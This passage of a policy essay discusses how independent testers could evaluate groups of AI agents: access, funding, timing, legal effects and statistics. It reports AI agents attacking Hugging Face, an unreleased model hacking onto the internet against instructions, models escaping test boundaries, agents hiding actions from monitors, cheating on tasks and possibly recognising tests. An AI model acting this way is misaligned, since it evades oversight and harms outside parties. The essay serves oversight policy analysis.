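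Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the analysis agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reported. METR thinks a capable human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but people couldn't have done the work in the time available. METR's main findings still deserve considerable weight because the investigators checked important parts in other ways. For example, they discovered that their early set of transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity and obtained a larger set from OpenAI. An analysis agent then searched the larger set for the sources of 100 random messages and found the exact action behind 93. Details that depend on how an AI agent interpreted another agent's reasoning are less certain.

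A mandatory test could measure the AI readers' accuracy directly. The tester could plant 50 known violations in the transcripts and count how many the readers find. People could also check a random sample of 300 separate passages that the readers marked as harmless. If they found no violations, the rule of three would put the share of such passages that contain one below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

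### What a tester can claim

Tests can most easily show that a failure is possible. One well-documented run can be enough if the tester rules out a fault in the sandbox and, preferably, reproduces the failure. If four sales agents form a cartel under realistic conditions, hundreds of runs elsewhere without a cartel don't refute that finding, though they may show that it is rare.

A tester can also show that one set-up is worse than another. Both set-ups use the same artificial environment, so some of its faults affect them equally. This comparison works well for large differences but badly for rare failures. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 independent runs of each set-up to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Detecting a fall from 20% to 5% takes only about 60 runs of each. The comparison can still mislead if agents recognise one set-up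 as a test more easily than the other.

With enough independent runs, the tester can put an upper limit on the failure rate under stated conditions. Narrow claims like this can be valuable. Conrad Stosz of the research organisation Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence on safety. Agents clearly do cheat on tasks, but Mallen said there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems don't do so in pursuit of a long-term goal beyond the task itself, which is reassuring about that one danger.

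No number of runs can show that a group of agents is safe in general, because that claim covers partners, layouts and later versions that nobody tested. A marketplace could instead ask for a statement such as "in 3,000 independent runs with these versions and these classes of partner, no sales agent joined a cartel". This would support an upper limit of about 0.1% on the chance that a sales agent joins a cartel in a run under those conditions. A supplier that replaced its model the following week would need new evidence to make the same claim.

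## Who does the testing, with what access and money

The tester in the invented marketplace had every supplier's real agent, a full record of their messages and enough computing power for thousands of runs. Outsiders who test frontier AI usually have much less. Their access depends largely on who appoints them, who pays them and what the developer has agreed to.

### Four kinds of tester

A law could assign testing to a government body, a licensed private organisation (an IVO), a firm the developer hires, or evaluators embedded at the developer. The table's IVO row follows the FRONTIER Act, and the other rows describe how testing works today.

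| Tester | Who chooses and pays | What it may see | Who controls publication | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government body | The legislature pays; the developer chooses whether to take part | What the developer agrees to share | The government, within the terms of the agreement | The government may also buy the product or want its own country's companies to succeed |
| Licensed IVO | The developer chooses and presumably pays | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The IVO reports to the regulator; the developer publishes a redacted copy | The IVO wants the developer to keep it on |
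| Contracted evaluator | The developer chooses and usually pays | What the contract allows, often little more than the model | The developer often has to approve the report | The evaluator wants the next contract |
| Embedded evaluator | The two sides negotiate; the developer approves staff, and some evaluators refuse payment | Some internal models, records and staff | The evaluator writes the report; the developer can redact it | The evaluator wants to keep its access, and its staff work beside the people they assess |

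These categories overlap because "embedded" describes where testers work rather than who appointed them. An IVO or a government body could embed its staff too.

Government testers can do good work under voluntary agreements. In July 2025, CAISI looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), early access helped CAISI's team understand how the product was built before attacking the released version. The team found two new vulnerabilities that at first looked useless to an attacker, then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent to create an attack that worked about half the time. The team needed to understand the software around the model as well as the model itself, and testers will need that understanding even more when they test a group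 of agents.

A government body doesn't depend on the developer for income, but it has interests of its own. Intelligence agencies may want to use a model that another part of government is testing, and the Department of Commerce, to which CAISI belongs, exists partly to promote American business. Governments also choose what to test for. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to Allow US Government Early Access to Frontier Models*, the June 2026 executive order asked companies to take part in tests of "advanced cyber capabilities", so price-fixing among agents is unlikely to be a priority.

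A contract can give the developer a lot of control even when the tester publishes its results. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its public account that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve it. Readers can't check whether OpenAI changed any findings. The developer can also decide which question the tester answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm claims about capabilities and safeguards or add evidence for them. If a developer makes no claims about groups of agents, an assessor given that task has nothing to confirm about them.

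IVOs would have stronger rights of access, but the developer would still choose among them. If one had a reputation for mild reports, most developers would prefer it, and the others would be under pressure to soften theirs. To limit this, Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, and imposing a waiting period on people moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also suggest a separate body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit companies listed in the United States.

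### What a group test needs beyond a finished model

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this could not have caught the behaviour behind the July attack on Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend on the controls around a model, for example on whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere the model runs. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator. But the argument clearly holds for the July attack, which came mostly from an unreleased model.

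For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a second version described as "railfree", the model's unedited reasoning, answers to a questionnaire and a guide to setting up the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. With these, METR could run the model as a coding agent. To find out how hundreds of OpenAI's own agents behave together, it would also have needed:

- The orchestration code, which starts the agents, gives them their instructions and decides who can send messages to whom. Without it, a tester has to rebuild the group and may end up testing a different one.
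- The messages and files that agents exchange, along with each agent's reasoning. These show whether an agent joined an attack because another agent asked it to or because it had its own reason.
- Logs of the company's internal use of agents. A tester can use these to check whether the sandbox resembles real work, and to look for behaviour that nobody thought to test.
- Earlier checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from partway through training. By running the same group on several checkpoints, a tester can find out roughly when a behaviour appeared.
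- Enough computation to run the whole group many times. An ordinary customer account may have limits that prevent a tester from starting 1,000 agents at once.

The tester must also be able to ask for more records. METR's investigators could complete their partial set of transcripts from the July incident only because OpenAI gave them more. Where the logs come from also matters. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, notes that the agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal systems, which is another reason to want logs that the agents couldn't have altered.

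Developers have reasons to resist such requests. They worry that evaluators could take company secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building. These precautions are sensible for code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and do little to weaken a test.

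Brundage and colleagues suggest that when information is too sensitive to share at all, an AI system could summarise it for the auditor. A summary might be fine for a contract or a training budget, but it would be a poor substitute for the messages between agents, because METR's own analysis agents often left out or misread important details.

### AI Assurance Levels

Two testers can report the same result based on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less for granted and examines more of the company.

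AAL-1 matches the industry's best practice when the paper appeared in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. In their view, the most advanced developers should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. It requires auditors to have more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect the conclusions. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

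In the payment job, an AAL-1 auditor might test a copy of the group, supplied by the shop company, and largely trust that it matched the real one. An AAL-2 auditor might compare that copy with the live system's code and logs, then interview the staff who approve the agents' work. Neither auditor could fully rule out that the company had prepared a better-behaved group for the audit. The levels don't measure safety, so an AAL-2 audit may well find that a system is dangerous.

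The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters especially for groups of agents, because a company can change a group's instructions and permissions in minutes. A mandate for the largest developers should therefore aim for AAL-2. Legislatures shouldn't demand AAL-4 yet, since no auditor could provide it.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

Embedded evaluation had been tried on a small scale before OpenAI made it a programme. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks working inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems. Mother Jones reported that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave the three investigators two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. To cover about 1,300 transcripts in that time, each investigator would have had to review roughly 70 a day.

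On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models, but their tasks and terms differ considerably.

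| Assessor | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
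| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks on site from early December; a longer assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

(In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.)

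Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI has to approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model, a selection of OpenAI's tests and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

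Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about internal-only models. Under this rule, it could not have told the public what it found about the model behind most of the July attack. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. It doesn't have to go to any regulator, whereas an IVO under the FRONTIER Act would send its findings to a government official.

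Apollo's team will work under "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the team can examine relevant code and training data, see the reasoning and rewards from training runs, and query checkpoints. This access covers only the models, periods and claims that both sides have agreed on. OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it would be embarrassing. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

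Apollo can't publish something important it learns in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo may report that it declined, according to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes these terms at length. A company can fairly object to an assessor publishing office rumours as findings, but the rule also lets OpenAI keep a fact out of the report when several employees know it and nobody wrote it down.

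Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reported that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

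Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was inappropriately sharing information during outside safety work. Justified or not, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

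OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and can use a set process to get statements about things they learn informally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. The accord calls for less than employee-like access, so OpenAI could satisfy it without keeping Altman's promise.

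The critics are right that this isn't employee-like access, and Transluce agrees with them about its own pilot. The lack of access to internal messages is probably the most serious limit for anyone who wants to understand groups of agents. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board in June and let the run continue. An assessor who could read the staff's messages might have found this out the same day, but one who had only the model would never have learned it.

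None of the four tasks focuses on how agents interact. METR has the most freedom to study this because it can choose what to look for in the training run, and OpenAI's own review found that such runs can reinforce improvised communication between agents. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the attack on Hugging Face as an example. OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower than METR proposed, and an assessment of one training run seems to leave out the incident analysis, the part of the proposal most relevant to groups of agents.

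The pilot had already caused friction by early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had earlier described the pilot as an ambitious first step, so it may have expected the scope to grow sooner. The dispute illustrates why a mandate should set a minimum level of access in law, since Apollo can complain in public or leave but can't compel OpenAI to show it more.

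### What the evaluators ask for

Six days after Altman's promise, more than 100 researchers and leaders of testing organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set out five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the companies, have full control of their reports and never accept payment that depends on the findings.
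2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company can redact only to protect critical interests, such as security or customers' privacy, and only for a limited time.
4. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that will survive such conclusions.
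5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees who do similar work, except to the sensitive data of customers and other outsiders.

OpenAI's programme meets the second condition quite well, because it involves four organisations with different skills. It falls well short of the fifth. On the third condition, OpenAI lets Transluce and Apollo describe the limits on their work, which is more than METR and Redwood could do in the summer. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. But OpenAI can still ask Transluce to remove any "non-public information", which covers far more than the critical interests in the letter.

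Several signatories, including Transluce's chief executive, run or work for organisations that would do this testing, so they stand to gain from wider access and secure funding. This is a reason to check each condition on its merits, and most are justified. The fourth is the hardest to achieve through voluntary agreements, because a company can end one by not renewing it.

Goodfire is a harder case under the first condition. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined, according to a report in The Information cited by thezvi. Goodfire remains independent, but a tester has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might buy it. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and a law should require both. Since Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, a regulator shouldn't count its work as an independent test anyway.

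A mandate could require large developers to pay a levy into a common fund, which the regulator would use to pay testers it chose. A tester could then write a harsh report without losing the client. If the levy were 0.1% of spending on AI development, a developer that spent $10 billion over three years, the minimum for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, would pay about $3.3 million a year. Six such developers would together pay about $20 million a year. However, the regulator would have to assign testers with the right skills, and political pressure could lead it to favour lenient ones.

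### Testing rival companies' agents together

Even with full access to OpenAI, a tester couldn't test how OpenAI's agents interact with Google's. To test the hardware marketplace, the tester needs agents from a dozen competing suppliers, built on models from several developers, and all of these companies have information they want to keep secret.

Trade secrets are the most obvious obstacle. A sales agent's instructions may contain the lowest price its owner will accept, which the owner won't want rivals to see. The tester can reduce this problem by letting each owner run its agent on its own computers and passing only messages through the sandbox. Owners would then see roughly what they see in real trading. But an owner might recognise the test and swap in a more polite agent, so the tester would still need to inspect each agent privately and confirm which version was running.

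Terms of service can obstruct testing when companies haven't agreed to take part. A model provider may forbid customers to probe its safeguards, and a tester who deliberately provokes bad behaviour through an ordinary account could lose access. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbours", legal protections for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices. Compulsory testing would need similar protections, or a provider could block it by enforcing its standard contract.

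Competition law may also complicate testing. The United States and the EU both restrict agreements between competitors and some exchanges of sensitive information, such as planned prices. A careless test for price-fixing could show competing suppliers one another's pricing instructions and so help them fix prices. A neutral tester that keeps each company's information separate and publishes only general results should carry much less risk. Competition authorities could publish guidance before any tests begin, since companies might otherwise refuse lawful tests on their lawyers' advice.

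One possible arrangement is reciprocal access, which OpenAI and Anthropic tried in August 2025. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other’s AI Models* describes how the two companies tested models including Claude Opus 4 and o3 for, among other things, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). Reciprocal access costs little, and the testers know the technology very well. But each company has a commercial interest in the other's results, and both may test gently if they expect to test each other again. OpenAI stressed that the aim was to understand general tendencies, not to rank anyone. The companies also assessed how models behaved individually, which is easier to arrange than a test in which their agents interact.

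With reference agents, rivals would not need to cooperate. A testing body would build and maintain a library of agents that represent typical partners, such as a seller that bluffs or a buyer that follows planted instructions. Every company's agents would be tested against the same set, so results would be comparable, and no company would reveal anything to another. However, the library will lag behind real agents, and developers may train their agents to do well against it. The testing body could keep part of the library secret and replace some of it every few months. It should also check the library regularly against traffic from real marketplaces.

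A neutral government sandbox would give the most realistic results. CAISI already has voluntary agreements with developers, so it would be a natural host in the United States. It could bring several companies' agents together while keeping each company's instructions hidden from the others. But foreign companies might not trust an American agency with their systems, and a sandbox that stored several developers' unreleased models would attract spies. Keeping the models on their owners' computers would reduce that danger.

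A private organisation could host the sandbox instead. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. This is encouraging evidence that rival companies will trust the same outsider with sensitive material. But METR didn't have to run the companies' agents together, and the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose.

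That approval would be a bigger problem in a joint test, because a passage about how four companies' agents interact may contain information from all four. If each company independently objected to 10% of such passages, at least one company would object to about 34% of them (1 − 0.9⁴). A law should let the testing body decide these disputes and let the companies appeal.

Reference agents are the best choice for routine tests because a company can be tested without waiting for others. A neutral sandbox is better for occasional tests of important marketplaces, where the regulator can require the platform to bring its members. Reciprocal tests could begin at once and would help people learn how to run the other kinds, but they should not be accepted as independent evidence.

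### Budgets and staff

CAISI has a budget of about $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has proposed $84 million. The difference matters for group tests because their computing costs can be very large.

One of the few published costs is the roughly $400,000 of computing credits that METR used to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The credits paid only for reading and analysis, not for running the agents again. At that price, CAISI's whole budget would pay for about 37 investigations if it spent nothing on salaries, and $84 million would pay for 210.

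Running them would cost more. Suppose a test uses 1,200 agents, each producing 50 tokens a second for 12 hours:

1,200 × 50 × 43,200 ≈ 2.6 billion tokens

At an invented price of $10 per million tokens, one run costs about $26,000, not counting the text the agents read. Ruling out a 1% chance of an attack takes about 300 runs without an attack, which would cost about $7.8 million, more than half of CAISI's budget. With $84 million, CAISI could afford several such tests a year, but not one for every large developer after every major change.

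The developer should therefore provide the computation. $7.8 million is less than a tenth of one percent of what a company spends if it puts $10 billion into AI development over three years. OpenAI already covers computing costs for Transluce, which suggests that developers don't find this unreasonable. The tester would still have to choose the number of runs, because a developer that limits the computation also determines the smallest failure rate the tester can detect.

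Skilled people may be harder to find than money. METR and Redwood sent one researcher each to the summer pilot, and three people investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo's team of six will do 24 person-months of work in four months, on a narrow set of questions at one developer. If a law required an assessment of that size every six months at five developers, the work would take 240 person-months a year, or 20 people working full time. An established industry could manage that number, but the testers need experience with large groups of agents, and most people who have it work for the developers.

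Strict rules on conflicts of interest would shrink the pool further. A researcher who has to wait two years after leaving OpenAI before assessing it will have badly outdated knowledge of its systems. A shorter wait would help, and one that applied only to the former employer would let the researcher assess Google in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues would also allow small organisations to form consortia, so that a specialist in agents could work with a larger audit firm instead of building one.

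Testers also need staff and equipment to keep the agents contained. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the boundaries of cyber tests at two of its outside testing partners. A licence to run hacking tests on groups of agents should therefore depend on the tester's ability to contain them as well as its expertise, and few organisations are likely to qualify at first.

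## When tests happen and what follows from them

Few organisations could test large groups of agents at first, so lawmakers have to use the testers' time carefully. The law could require testing during a model's training, before the developer uses the model internally, before release, or continuously after release.

### Four moments for a test

A testing requirement is easiest to enforce at release. The system is nearly finished, and the tester can run the agents with the instructions and software that customers will get. But testing at this point delays the release, so developers have a reason to keep it short. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described evaluation to NPR as a cycle of testing and fixing that comes before the decision to release. A tester who arrives two weeks before launch will rarely complete that cycle more than once.

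Apollo Research objects to testing only the final version of a model. This objection clearly applies to the attack on Hugging Face, since most of the agents ran on a model that would never have had a release test. Apollo adds that some of the most severe losses of control may happen while a developer is using a model internally, and that a model may recognise when it is being tested.

The objection is less convincing when applied to every incident of 2026. The agents in AISI's cyber evaluation misbehaved while running on finished models, so tests of finished models can reveal this kind of behaviour. A few of the agents in the July attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and testing a group of agents running on that model with impossible tasks might have given some warning.

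As an alternative, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes testing models during training, mainly to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The final version of a scheming model can escape detection only if it chooses carefully when to misbehave and people can't follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier version may be less careful, or its reasoning may be easier to follow. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, but thinks it likely enough to justify looking.

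Evaluators could test intermediate versions of the model, inspect the data and tasks the developer trains it on, or review how the developer responded to any bad behaviour it noticed. That review matters because a developer that repeatedly trains away alarming reasoning may end up with a model that only looks better.

These assessments concern single models, but evaluators could adapt them to groups. They could run the same 200 agents on five successive versions of a model and count how often the agents set up improvised channels. If the count rose, evaluators might find in the training data which tasks rewarded the behavior. Because this work runs alongside training, it need not delay a release. But the methods are immature. Apollo admits that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in practice, so it isn't clear what a correct test would look like, even with perfect access.

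The case for testing before internal use is simpler, because an unreleased model can already cause harm outside the company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes a second incident that OpenAI disclosed in the same week as its role in the July attack. An unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such events to a new aircraft falling on bystanders during a test flight. Apollo Research adds that AI systems inside a company may start using other AI systems, perhaps with wide permissions, before anyone has fully assessed them.

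But internal use has no launch date, and a developer may run a new version within hours of saving it. A law would need a more specific trigger, such as the first time that more than 100 agents on a new model share infrastructure and have access to tools. The test could be fairly short. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written when the institute mostly tested single models, describes a light tier of automated tests that takes one to two weeks, including the report. More intensive testing follows only if the results are worrying or surprising. During testing, the developer could keep working with fewer agents in a sealed sandbox.

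After release, testers can observe how the agents behave with real customers and partners. Earlier tests of a shop's customer-service agent cannot cover every agent that customers will later send to argue about refunds. But by the time a tester finds a problem, it may already have harmed people.

No single moment is enough. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors:

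- training did not reward subversion
- strong evaluations suggest that the model has no tendency towards it
- the model never attempted it during internal use
- the developer would detect the reasoning behind an attempt

An evaluator can't check the claim about rewards without training records, or the claim about use without internal logs, and can't get either from the finished model. A law should therefore require the largest developers to have the long test done before wide internal use. The release test could then be a shorter check that the finished system still resembles the one the evaluator examined.

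### When a group needs another test

A result covers only the group that the tester saw, so a law has to define which changes end its validity.

| Change | Why it matters | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It can alter every agent's behaviour at once | Full test |
| More agents | Possible links grow faster than the group: 20 agents form 190 pairs, and 40 form 780 | Full test when the number doubles; the main scenarios again for smaller growth |
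| New tools or permissions | Agents may combine them with what others can already do | Test of dangerous capability with the new tools |
| New outside partners | The operator can't control how they behave | Test with several representatives of the new kind of partner |

The AI Security Institute would also retest after fine-tuning for a specific field or an increase in how much text a model can handle at once. It would do the same after outside developments, such as a new framework for building agents, because they may let users get more from a system that its developer hasn't changed.

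An operator that changes its agents every week can't repeat a full test every week. The tester could instead test the group at its limits. If the shop registers a maximum of 20 workers and a fixed set of tools, and the tester runs the group with all of them, the shop can later use fewer workers or tools without another test. But a smaller group may occasionally behave worse, as in the pricing experiments where smaller groups of sellers raised prices more, so the tester should also test a few smaller groups.

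Small changes can also add up. An operator might edit one instruction a week and claim each time that the change was trivial. The law should require the current system to be compared with the last tested version, rather than with last week's.

The EU AI Act requires reassessment after a "substantial modification", but Nugteren points out that this concept assumes separate events, while agents with memory may adapt continuously. She wants guidance on when such learning counts as a substantial modification. Until that guidance exists, a crude but workable solution would be to have test results expire after a fixed period, such as six months, regardless of what the operator has changed.

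### What a result can lead to

Suppose a tester runs a group of agents 300 times, and in two of the runs the agents attack a computer outside their task. The observed rate is about 0.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.4%. If the legal limit is 1%, the tester can't tell whether the group meets it. About 420 more runs without an attack would bring the top of that range below 1%. At the invented price of $26,000 a run used earlier, those runs would cost about $11 million.

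The table shows what would follow from this result under five possible legal effects, and what happens if the evaluator hasn't finished by the planned release date.

| Effect | Two attacks in 300 runs | A late evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The public learns the range and can judge it | The public learns nothing, unless the developer must announce that the test is unfinished |
| Duty to respond | The developer must explain or fix the behaviour, whatever the exact rate | The developer has nothing to respond to |
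| Conditions on use | The developer can run a smaller or more isolated group while testing continues | Provisional conditions can apply until the report arrives |
| Veto | The outcome depends on who has to prove what | The system waits, or goes out untested |
| Emergency order | The result alone probably doesn't show imminent danger | Officials can act on other evidence |

Publishing findings takes few resources and works well when the findings are uncertain, but it may not change what a developer does. Hatheway argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. Apollo Research similarly warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

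A duty to respond is stronger, but only if somebody checks the response. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but CNA reported that the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes. A law should give the tester time and access to repeat the test after a repair, because otherwise the public has only the developer's word that the repair worked.

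A veto is the strongest routine effect of a test and depends most on the burden of proof. Two attacks in 300 runs will block a system if the developer must show that the attack rate is below 1%, but not if the regulator must show that it is above 1%. A legislature should openly decide who bears the burden, since that choice may matter more than the limit.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether the government should have a veto over releases. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed compulsory evaluations by CAISI, which could recommend safeguards but not block a release. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a system that failed testing. The Institute for Security and Technology accepts that OpenAI's plan avoids making one agency the censor of new technology. But it considers the plan weakest against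 catastrophes, because neither disclosure nor later liability prevents one.

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) favours a veto but wants every decision to be time-bound and as reversible as possible. A mistaken block would then delay the product by some weeks rather than end it. Reversing a mistaken approval is harder, especially for an open model that people have already downloaded.

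Emergency powers are useful when danger appears suddenly, but they are a poor substitute for regular tests. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who hadn't taken part in earlier evaluations. Sexton reports that the government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why, and sees this as an argument for a predictable process. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, also wants the government to be able to press companies to fix gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

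Conditions on use suit groups of agents especially well. An operator can reduce the number of agents, close a message channel or revoke access to a password, any of which may reduce the danger while keeping the system in use. After two attacks in 300 runs, a regulator could allow the group to work without network access until the tester completes the further runs. Conditions can fail, so the tester should also run the restricted group.

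### When the reviewer misses its deadline

Developers reasonably want a time limit on reviews. But OpenAI's June proposal would let a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff or hardware. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission".

Suppose a reviewer has one team, each review takes 20 working days, and a developer may release its system if the review isn't finished within 30 working days of submission. If three developers submit systems on the same day, the team will finish the reviews on days 20, 40 and 60, so two developers can release their systems before their reviews are complete. With a second team, only one can, and with a third, none can. The same law therefore has more practical effect when the government hires more teams.

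The Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that faster development and rising computing costs are already straining evaluators. Multi-agent systems would lengthen the queue for testing because they need many runs and frequent retests. A developer could also choose to submit a system when the reviewer was busy, or use up the review time by supplying records slowly.

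The Institute for Security and Technology suggests funding that matches the workload, or a limited extension in place of automatic permission. In the example, a 30-day extension would give the single team time to finish all three reviews. But with six submissions, the last review would end on day 120, so an extension can't make up for a lack of staff for long. An open-ended extension would let a slow or hostile agency keep a harmless product off the market indefinitely.

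For groups of agents, provisional conditions would be a better default. If the deadline passes before the review is finished, the developer could release the system with limits, for example no more than 20 connected agents and no access to payments. The limits would end when the review did, or after a fixed extension unless the reviewer gave evidence for keeping them. The review period should start only when the tester has a working copy of the system and the necessary records, so that the developer gains nothing from delay.

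### When no agent malfunctioned

In the 2010 "Flash Crash", a single large sell order set off reactions among automated trading systems that temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in US stock market value within minutes. Nugteren uses it as an example of serious harm in which no individual system malfunctioned. AI agents could cause something similar in the hardware marketplace.

Suppose one company's forecasting agent detects a rise in orders and predicts a shortage of servers. A supplier's agent reads the forecast and raises its minimum order from 40 servers to 400. A manufacturer's agent, instructed to avoid running out, buys 400. The forecasting agent detects the larger order and predicts a worse shortage. Together the agents create the shortage they were trying to avoid, even though each does roughly what its owner wanted.

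The law should require whoever can change the interaction most easily to do so, and let the companies argue about compensation later. A rule that makes the faulty agent's owner responsible wouldn't help here. In this case, the platform could require a human to approve any order ten times larger than usual, and the forecasting company could exclude orders that followed its own forecast. In a single-operator system, the operator can make such changes itself. Where agents meet on the open internet, each operator would have to limit what its own agent does, and a regulator would have to coordinate them.

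Someone has to notice the loop before anyone can fix it, and separate company reports could miss it. The forecaster's report would show an accurate count of orders, the supplier's would show a cautious sales policy, and the manufacturer's would show an unusually large purchase. The EU also splits reports between authorities. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. Nugteren concludes that no authority gets a complete picture of how the agents interacted.

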